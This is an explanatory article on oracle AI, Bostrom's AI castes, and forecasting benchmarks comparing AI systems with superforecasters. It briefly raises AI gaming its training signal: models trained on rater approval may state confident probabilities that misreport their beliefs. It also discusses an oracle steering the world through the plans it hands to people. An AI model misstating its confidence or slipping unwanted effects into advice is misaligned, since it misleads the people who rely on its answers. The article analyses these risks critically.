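# Would a highly capable AI be a far better oracle than any human, and what would that mean for decisions?

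## What is an oracle AI, and what would make one better than a human expert?

An oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. Anything that follows from an answer happens because a person read it and acted on it. The idea comes from discussions in the 2000s about superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. People who worried about what such a machine might do if it could act freely asked whether they could use its knowledge without letting it act.

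Machines such as pocket calculators have long answered questions better than people within a narrow field. The harder case is a system that answers questions on any subject, asked in ordinary language, better than specialists in that subject do.

"Oracle" has an older meaning in computability theory, where it is a black box that instantly solves a given problem, possibly one that no program could solve, as a comment on Arbital's *Oracle* (an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment) points out. An oracle AI, by contrast, is a program running on hardware with limited data and time, and it can be wrong.

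### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The name "oracle AI" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the *Oracle AI* page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early argument. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the oracle with other types, or "castes", of advanced AI. Grace (2014) gives his definitions in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for an online reading group on the book. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, pursuing objectives that may be long-range. For example, an oracle asked about malaria might describe a vaccine. A genie told to end malaria would make the vaccine, distribute it and stop. A sovereign might start working on malaria without being asked.

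Genies and sovereigns are agents, meaning that they choose actions to bring about particular outcomes. An oracle may or may not be an agent, because the definition restricts only how the system affects the world, not how it works inside. Bostrom allowed for both a tool with nothing agent-like about it and a rational agent that can act only by answering. Arbital treats oracles as agents, classing them as a subtype of genie whose single standing task is to answer questions safely.

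In Grace's summary of Bostrom's view, each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately do. An oracle could write the blueprints for whatever a genie would have built, though a person would then have to act on them. Bostrom used this to argue against a heavily contained genie, since anyone who means to restrict the machine that much might as well deny it the access it needs to build things and ask for blueprints instead. He thought it less obvious that oracles are the safest caste once one counts factors such as dependence on a single human.

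### Where the idea came from

*Re: Passive AI*, a message Bostrom sent to a mailing list in December 2005, is an early record of the proposal. The list's members were arguing about how to build the first machine with general human-level intelligence, and one suggestion was to give it the goal of remaking the world in line with humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Bostrom replied that the goal of answering questions, under some simple limits, seemed easier to write down. His example was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. People could then ask a superintelligence what would happen if they took various actions before taking any of them, and how to make the next AI safer.

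He told the list that he had no settled opinion on the idea. In an undated online comment, he wrote that it had "at least something going for it" and deserved further consideration. He added that he was not at all sure the necessary limits would be easier to specify than a full set of human values, but that nobody had yet persuaded him that they wouldn't be.

The proposal met objections from the start. Bostrom was replying to Michael Wilson, who had written that asking an oracle for a plan lets it reshape the world through the person asking. Wilson thought that making an oracle publicly available would be hopelessly naive, but that careful researchers using one in secret would probably reduce the overall risk. Three years later, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that people keep reinventing the oracle, usually because they think a machine that only answers questions would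 need no goals. He replied that answering questions well itself requires goals.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) wrote the first long academic treatment of oracle AI, *Thinking inside the box*. They examined and criticised each proposed method of controlling an oracle, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. LessWrong's page reports this as oracles "probably being safer", which is slightly stronger than the "might be" in the paper's abstract.

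### What people might ask

Whether an oracle would be better than an expert depends a good deal on the question. Engineers in a city that floods could ask how high the river stood in the worst flood on record. The answer is a settled fact, and a better source gets more such questions right and indicates when the records don't contain the answer. A competent hydrologist with access to the archive will also get nearly all of them right, so the oracle's advantage here is mostly speed and breadth.

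The engineers could also ask for a proof that the equations in their flood model always have a solution. A checker can establish whether the proof is valid, so the engineers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. For this kind of question, a better oracle is one that can prove things nobody else has managed to prove. Such an oracle isn't necessarily useful. Arbital describes a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory, but its editors say they can't see how to use that capability to save the world.

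A forecaster asked whether a river will overtop its levee next year should give a probability, such as 15%. The outcome of a single year can't show whether that was a good forecast. Over many questions, a better forecaster's probabilities are closer to what happens.

Suppose the engineers ask instead whether the river will overtop the levee if they raise it by a metre. This calls for a conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if someone takes a stated action. Decision-makers usually want conditional forecasts, but they are harder to grade because we see only the outcome of the action taken. If the city raises the levee, nobody finds out what the river would have done to the old one.

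"Should we raise the levee?" is partly a question about values, because the answer depends on who pays, how much the farms downstream count, and how much risk the residents will accept. Two oracles with identical forecasts could give opposite advice, and no later event would show which was right. Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy, described on LessWrong's page, therefore separates advisors from two other types of oracle. A predictor turns data into probabilities for future data, a question-answerer responds to a stated question, and an advisor works out what people ought to do. According to the page, an advisor would need a full specification of human values. That seems too strong for many everyday cases. The engineers can supply the values themselves by asking, for example, "Which option floods the fewest homes for under $50 million?", which they can answer by comparing conditional forecasts.

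Finally, they could ask the system to design their flood defences. People can judge a plan only by what happens once someone carries it out, including effects that nobody thought to ask about. The engineers choose which options to compare when they ask for conditional forecasts, but if they ask for a plan, the system searches a far larger set of options and returns one, using criteria that the engineers may never have fully spelled out. Wilson's objection of 2005 applies most strongly to requests for plans. Bostrom's message of that year included both kinds of request without separating them. His examples were asking what would happen if we did various things, which calls for conditional forecasts, and asking for drugs to cure cancer, which calls for a design.

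Bostrom pointed out in his book that open-ended questions have many true answers, so the system also needs some way to rank them by how informative or appropriate they are. An oracle's answer could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what the asker needed.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasts allow the clearest comparison between a machine and an expert, because both can write down a probability before the outcome is known. But people then need a way to grade those probabilities, since a dry day does not prove that a forecaster was wrong to give rain an 80% chance.

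One test of a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. A good forecaster must be calibrated, but calibration is far from enough. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells the residents nothing they didn't know. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make this point about forecasts taken from the historical record, which are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely. They say a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

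The Brier score captures both in one number. It is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In 1950, when Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* appeared, meteorologists had been quarrelling for more than half a century over how to grade a weather forecast. For $n$ yes-or-no questions, with stated probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $x_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), the score is the average squared gap:

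$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors, Gneiting and Raftery among them, add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no" and put a minus sign in front, which turns the same two results into −0.08 and −1.28. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which version is in use.)

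In the rainy town, the forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21. Over 200 days, a colleague might say 90% on 50 days and 10% on the other 150, with rain on 45 of the 50 and 15 of the 150. The colleague is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09. The difference comes entirely from sharpness, and a superhuman forecaster would have to show this kind of difference.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Call the forecaster's true belief $q$ and the stated probability $p$. The expected score is

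$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on what the forecaster says, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero only when $p = q$. Someone who believes 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 if they say 0.8, 0.17 if they say 0.9, and 0.20 if they claim certainty.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the town graded its forecasters by the plain gap between $p$ and the outcome, without squaring, and a smaller gap was better. Someone who believes 0.8 would expect a gap of 0.32 by being honest and 0.20 by claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery show that a similar "linear score" for forecasts of continuous quantities has the same fault. Developers adjust an AI model towards whatever gets a good score, so if they use an improper rule, they train the model to misstate its probabilities.

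The derivation assumes that the forecaster's announcement doesn't change $q$. This is reasonable for rain but much less so for a bank run, because predicting a run can affect whether people withdraw their money.

Proper scoring rules can also rank forecasters differently. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster gives 99.9% to an event that doesn't occur, the penalty is 0.998 under the Brier rule and about 6.9 under the logarithmic rule. At 99.999%, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the logarithmic one rises to about 11.5. Which forecaster is better may therefore depend on how much weight one gives to confident errors. Comparing scores across different sets of questions means little, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, because some things are easier to predict than others. A fair test of an oracle against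 an expert gives both the same questions on the same day.

### Today's systems and the ideal

An essay in Quillette (2024) compared ChatGPT to Bostrom's oracle, and customised versions of it that can take actions to his genie. The comparison is loose. Developers train the language models behind such chatbots in stages. At first, a model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the developers grade it with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. A model at this stage is something like Muehlhauser's predictor, though it predicts text. Developers then train it further on human ratings of its answers, or on whether it completed a task, such as getting a program to run. Neither of those is a proper scoring rule for the claims in the answer. If raters like a confident tone, a flat "yes" scores higher than "about 80%", as in the town that didn't square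 the gap.

Many of these systems also take actions such as searching the web, running code and editing files, and some send messages or make purchases for their users. Developers had no technical need to add these abilities. *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?*, an explainer on the proposal, notes that developers have been quite willing to connect their systems to the internet and that an oracle's code may be easy to turn into a full agent.

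Automated forecasting systems come closer to the ideal because they output a probability, which their builders can grade with a proper scoring rule. Most consist of a general-purpose language model and a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools such as news search, and combines its outputs into one estimate. The model is usually the same kind that developers trained on ratings and tasks.

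### Three claims in one

The usual argument for building an oracle is that a highly capable AI would be a far better adviser than any human. This combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that its answers would be more accurate. People can test this by scoring answers that events later settle, but conditional forecasts and plans are much harder to test. The second is that greater accuracy would improve decisions. It doesn't when the asker would have done the same thing anyway or asks about the wrong thing. For example, a perfect forecast of next year's rain is little use to a city that has already finished construction. The third is that relying on the oracle would be safe. Very accurate answers don't establish this, because a plan can work exactly as described and still do something its readers would have refused if they had understood it.

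## Do AI systems already forecast better than the best humans?

Forecasting is the cleanest test of whether an AI answers better than an expert, partly because neither can have learned the answers in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes of one forecasting benchmark that outcomes that haven't happened yet can't be in a model's training data.

The human benchmark for AI is superforecasters, whose forecasts have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in scored tournaments. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

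Many researchers avoid the wait this test requires by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events that happened after its training data ends. Answers can still leak in, because cutoff dates are imprecise and a search for old articles sometimes returns newer ones. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review built on 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, lists several claims of superhuman forecasting that depend on backtests and treats none of them as conclusive. In one, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system and 0.0952 for a human crowd on 177 past questions. They had recalibrated the system's probabilities but not the crowd's, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

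Two projects wait for the outcomes and compare AI systems with selected human forecasters: ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and Metaculus's FutureEval.

### Inside a forecasting system

Cassi AI built the system that led the AI entrants on ForecastBench in July 2026. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes an earlier version with much the same structure. Suppose the question is whether OpenAI will file to list its shares before 15 March. The system first writes sub-questions, such as whether the company has hired banks, and turns them into search queries. It retrieves recent pages and discards the stale and irrelevant ones. Several language models read the rest and make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces a single probability.

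In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. When a question comes from one of these markets and Cassi's forecast is far from the price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

The developer xAI used a much simpler method. It gave one model the question and some search tools, ran it eight times and averaged the results. In January 2026 the two methods were tied.

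Averaging forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel. If three models give an event 60%, 70% and 90%, and it happens, their Brier scores average 0.087. The average forecast, 73%, gets a better (lower) score of 0.071. Averaging would also help if the event didn't happen, because the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the separate scores.

The instructions to the models often resemble advice to human beginners. Metaculus, for example, uses a published prompt to ask its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. It also tells them that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

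Some builders also adjust the final probability. They may fit a curve to past forecasts, so that if events given 70% have happened 80% of the time, a forecast of 70% is raised to 80%. Others forbid extreme probabilities, because one misread web page can produce a near-certain forecast that, if wrong, loses the points gained over months. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the top five bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. The review estimates that this lead equals about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

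The systems' clearest advantage is how much they can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. To answer one question, he writes, its system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

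### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which the Institute draws from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because many of them require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up numbers and working out how often something has happened.

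The superforecasters have answered only once. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, counts 39 of them, all forecasting on 21 July 2024. Today's AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the Institute has to correct for difficulty. It subtracts from each Brier score an estimate of how hard the question was. For market questions on the main leaderboard, that estimate is the Brier score of the market price $m$ on the day the forecasts were due:

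$$d = \text{average of } \left[(p-x)^2 - (m-x)^2\right]$$

As before, $p$ is the forecast and $x$ is the outcome. A negative $d$ means the forecaster beat the market. For example, if the market gave 90% to something that happened and a forecaster gave it 95%, that question contributes $0.0025 - 0.01 = -0.0075$.

By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives $d = -0.0173$. Cassi's system had $-0.0220$ on its own questions. The leaderboard converts such figures to a "Brier Index", on which 100 is perfect foresight and always answering 50% earns about 50:

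$$\text{Index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{d + C}\right)$$

The constant $C$ is the average difficulty of all the market questions, about 0.077 in August. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

The claim that AI has caught up comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the overall score, which weights dataset and market questions equally. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the leading xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which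 no AI system had done before.

A high p-value is weak evidence that two forecasters are equal, because a small sample can produce one even when there is a real gap. The human half of the market comparison has only those 57 questions. The Institute's phrase "likely parity" seems about right to me for such data, and it is more careful than many of the headlines.

Progress has been slightly faster than the Institute expected. In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that AI systems would match the superforecasters on dataset questions in June, on market questions in August and overall in November. The systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May and passed them on market questions at the end of June.

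The Institute's main caveat is that its human baseline dates from 2024. The difficulty correction has to cover the time since then, so it becomes less reliable each month. The Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it yet.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, has disputed the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline hasn't been updated, but people's forecasting skill probably hasn't changed much in two years. The superforecasters' working conditions are a stronger objection. They worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they faced many questions under severe time pressure,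 with about eight people on each, whereas even a basic commission from the company gets at least 16.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair. This objection was stronger when the leading entries were single models, but systems like Cassi's now combine several forecasts.

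Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Dataset questions suit machines, and developers can practise on them because the templates and sources are public. Some market questions are hardly different, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This is a fair point about what the benchmark covers, and few of its questions resemble the thinly documented political problems that Good Judgment's clients bring. But in April the company leaned on the market questions as the part of the test where superforecasters had a commanding lead, 80.3 to 75.8. That lead had gone by July. (The superforecasters' drop from 80.3 to 75.6 is an artefact, as Dominus shows. Their forecasts and their $d$ stayed the same while $C$ rose.)

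The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants a price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus calculated that submitting the price shown would score about 70.9 on the index. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The Institute's baseline models typically scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5, barely better than chance, when they didn't.

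Copying market prices can't explain Cassi's position, though, because its system scored well above what copying alone would. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some used them in their written reasoning. A good forecaster should use a good price when there is one, but the result is weaker evidence of how well these systems would do on the many questions that nobody trades.

The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in a backtest that started in November 2024. Good Judgment says the system matched the market and relied heavily on market trackers, while superforecasters beat the market. In September 2025, for example, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.0064 worse on the Brier score. The Federal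 Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

When developers submit hundreds of entries, a few will also do well by luck. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, but by mid-April three had fallen back below them. Dominus corrected for the 527 simultaneous tests and found that no entry, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat the market. Cassi and the superforecasters do pass an uncorrected test, and Dominus defends using that test because other people had already singled them out. This reason is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi, because the Institute singled out Cassi after seeing it do well on many of the same questions.

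### Professionals against bots

FutureEval avoids the problem of the old baseline because people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus put 297 scored questions to 173 bots. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus had selected for their track records, answered 99 of those questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus then compared the Pros with a team of ten bots. It chose the bots by their results on the other questions, so that lucky guesses on the 99 used for the comparison couldn't get a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

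Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score based on the logarithmic rule. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

$$S = 100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots' forecast is 70% and the Pros' is 80%, the bots score about −13 if the event happens and +41 if it doesn't.

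| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no significant gap (p = 0.935) |

The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last row comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. An average of −20 means roughly that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, the bots gave it 49%. At −1.25, the bots would have given it a little over 59%. (These translations are approximate because questions with numerical answers use a related formula.) The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the two intervals don't come close to overlapping. The change from spring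 to summer could easily be due to chance.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass its Pros around mid-2027. The projection was for single models with a standard prompt, whereas the bot team combines ten of the best purpose-built systems.

The Pros look stronger in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and in summer four did. The teams could still nearly tie because combining forecasts removes some of the bots' individual errors. Against the Pro team in spring, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots undid the benefit, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

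The individual ranking also penalises missed questions, because it adds up points. In spring, one of Preseen's bots had the fifth-highest average score but finished fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Metaculus considers the team contest a more rigorous comparison, since a ranking of many individuals is more likely to misplace someone by luck.

The Pros won 64% of the questions in spring, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though there were only 21 of those. The Pros also probably used AI themselves, because professional forecasters now use it for research.

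### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times reported. Hundreds of people and bots had forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

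This made more news than the FutureEval results, but it is weaker evidence. A season of the Cup has only about fifty questions, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that luck plays a large part in every such competition. Whoever comes first out of hundreds is likely to have been lucky as well as good. The rankings were also still changing late in the season. On 20 August, AIs had held first, fourth and fifth place.

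Entrants also earn points for being close to the truth for longer. A bot can answer every question early and update its forecasts whenever there is news, which most people in the Cup don't have time to do. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans, in the top 3%. Among the 54 who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, it was still 33rd, in the lower half. The people who enter also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. De Neufville, whose own company's system came third in the spring, describes these as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

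### Profits, and who is selling

Trading profits are another kind of evidence, because an AI that can find questions on which a prediction market is wrong should be able to profit from them. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the Cup, reported a gain of 6% since June on an initial $100,000 at Kalshi, a prediction market. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million there in seven months.

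The second figure is a gain of about 55,000 times, or just under sixteen doublings, which luck alone could produce. If a million people each started with $35 and staked everything on sixteen fair coin tosses, about fifteen would end up with more than $2 million. Few traders bet like that, and Summer may well have had a real advantage, but millions of people use these markets and we mostly hear from the winners. The firms also report their own results, and a company whose AI lost money has little reason to mention it. Trading profits can also come from reacting to news faster or finding neglected markets, neither of which requires being better at forecasting in general.

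Nearly all the organizations in this debate have a commercial interest in the answer. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, while FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic sell AI forecasts to customers including hedge funds. Metaculus has interests on both sides, since it hires out its Pros and also offers an AI tool called Autocast. Hanania tried Autocast with the company's director of product in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*. These interests are a reason to give most weight to contests that publish their questions, rules and data, as ForecastBench and FutureEval do.

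### Near parity, not "far better"

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, but the same results are evidence that they are not far better. Even the upper end of FutureEval's spring interval, +2.37, is equivalent to the bots giving the actual outcome a probability of about 61% where the Pros gave it 60%. On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's advantage over the superforecasters is about 0.005 on the Brier scale, much less than the uncertainty in either score. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems lead top forecasters by a margin comparable to the one those forecasters held over AI in 2025.

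AI forecasts are already far cheaper than human ones. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. That could matter a great deal to people who would otherwise have no forecast at all, but it doesn't show that AI forecasts are more accurate.

AI systems that forecast as well as the best humans can also share their mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated progress in AI year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, within the year.

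The contests also provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead, or about the conditional forecasts that decision-makers usually want. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The Institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study forecasts of what an action would cause. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes.

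## How far beyond human experts could an oracle's answers go?

AI systems that have tied with the best human forecasters may level off near that level, or they may become much better. They will level off if people are already close to the limit of what anyone can know about the next few months. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander describes both possibilities and puts about 70% on AI becoming much better. Outside forecasting, AI's prospects of surpassing experts vary a great deal by subject, mostly because the available information is enough to settle the answer in some subjects and not in others.

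### Reading and practice

De Neufville used to think that people had an edge from living in the world and seeing how things tend to go. He now thinks that human forecasters often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do that analysis and base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. It can also follow obscure sources indefinitely. For example, Preseen's system monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels. De Neufville adds that these systems still can't read some web pages that people can, and he takes such easily fixed faults as a sign that the systems are not close to the limit of their abilities.

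Machines can also practise by forecasting past events, which people can't do with an open mind once they know the outcome. A developer can give a system only the news from before an election, change its instructions and run it again as often as they like, as Hindustan Times describes. As with any backtest, the weakness is that later information can leak in.

### Formulas against experts

The case for a machine advantage is much older than language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical formulas were better at tasks such as diagnosing patients and deciding on parole. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), he held that a fair comparison required giving both sides the same data and testing each formula on cases that hadn't been used to build it. The formulas almost always matched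 or beat the experts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) reached a similar conclusion from 136 studies.

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were more accurate than clinicians by a small margin, about 10% on average. If clinicians got 60 cases out of 100 right, a formula would get about 66. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

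Part of the formula's advantage is consistency. It always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas an expert's answer may change because they are tired or have just seen a similar case. If an expert's probabilities are right on average but vary around the right value with a standard deviation of $s$, this inconsistency worsens their expected Brier score by $s^2$. When $s$ is ten percentage points, the score is worse by 0.01, which is twice the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions.

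Mellers and colleagues report a similar pattern from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters. The project improved its volunteers' forecasts by training them, putting them in teams and grouping the best performers together. More than half of the improvement came from reducing noise, or random variation in the forecasts. An AI can gain from being more consistent, but once the noise is gone, further improvement has to come from better information or a better understanding of that information. Averaging many people's forecasts also already removes much of the noise.

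Formulas also need many similar cases to learn from. A psychiatrist can draw on records of thousands of patients, but an intelligence analyst can't observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war. Mellers and colleagues therefore doubted that the older results would apply to geopolitics. Language models partly avoid this problem because they can work from news reports and histories rather than tables of numbers, but they still have few comparable wars to learn from.

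Combining people and machines has often worked better than using either alone. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists and AI systems together were the most accurate at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and another with a similar result for skin cancer. Expert opinions would add almost nothing to a system far ahead of the experts, so the systems in those studies were not far ahead, and they were also much weaker than today's systems.

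### Where the available information settles the answer

In chess, the rules and the position determine the best move, though nobody can calculate it in full. A computer first beat the world champion in 1997. According to Astral Codex Ten, a one-pawn handicap was then enough to give humans the advantage again, and the handicap needed has since risen to about 2.4 pawns. Three pawns is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. After centuries of study, people were still far from the best possible play.

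Mathematics resembles chess in this respect, because a statement and a set of axioms determine whether a proof exists. Google DeepMind reported in July 2025 that one of its models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where dozens of the school students competing solved as many. De Neufville had doubted that language models could produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge, but by August 2026 he was writing that they could solve important open problems, and this had changed his mind.

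An open problem is one that no mathematician has solved, so an AI that solves one correctly goes beyond what any expert could have supplied. This doesn't show that the AI is better than mathematicians at everything they do, because few people may have worked on the problem, and developers tend to announce successes rather than failures.

In mathematics, a system can also reach a superhuman result when most of its attempts are poor, because it can try a thousand proofs and keep the one that passes a check. The engineers asking about next year's flood can't filter forecasts this way, because they have no way to check today which of a thousand is right.

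Medical diagnosis is a less clear case, because the patient already has the disease but the notes may not contain enough to identify it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, and the rest used only their normal reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from awarded points for the likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Doctors without GPT-4 had a median score of 74%. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than those doctors.

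The 95% confidence interval on that difference ran from 2 to 30 points, so the true lead could be trivial or very large. The test also left out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask and what to look for, because someone had already examined each patient, chosen the tests and written up the findings. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well do better on the same cases, but no system could beat doctors who score 74% by more than 26 points on this scale.

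### Where it doesn't

Some questions have no certain answer even for a forecaster who knows everything there is to know. Suppose that, given all of that knowledge, an event has a 30% chance of happening. The best possible forecast is 30%, and its expected Brier score is 0.21, the same as for the forecaster in the rainy town who said 30% every morning. No oracle can improve on this score, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event and not from a forecaster's mistakes. An expert who says 40% has an expected score of 0.22, so an oracle could improve on the expert by only 0.01.

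Nobody can observe the two parts separately. On ForecastBench's market questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083. An oracle can't do much better if most of that is irreducible, but it could if most of it comes from mistakes.

An oracle also wouldn't have "everything there is to know." If a government has decided to call an election and kept the decision well hidden, more intelligence won't reveal it. But good reasoning can sometimes make up for missing information. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25% to 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified material.

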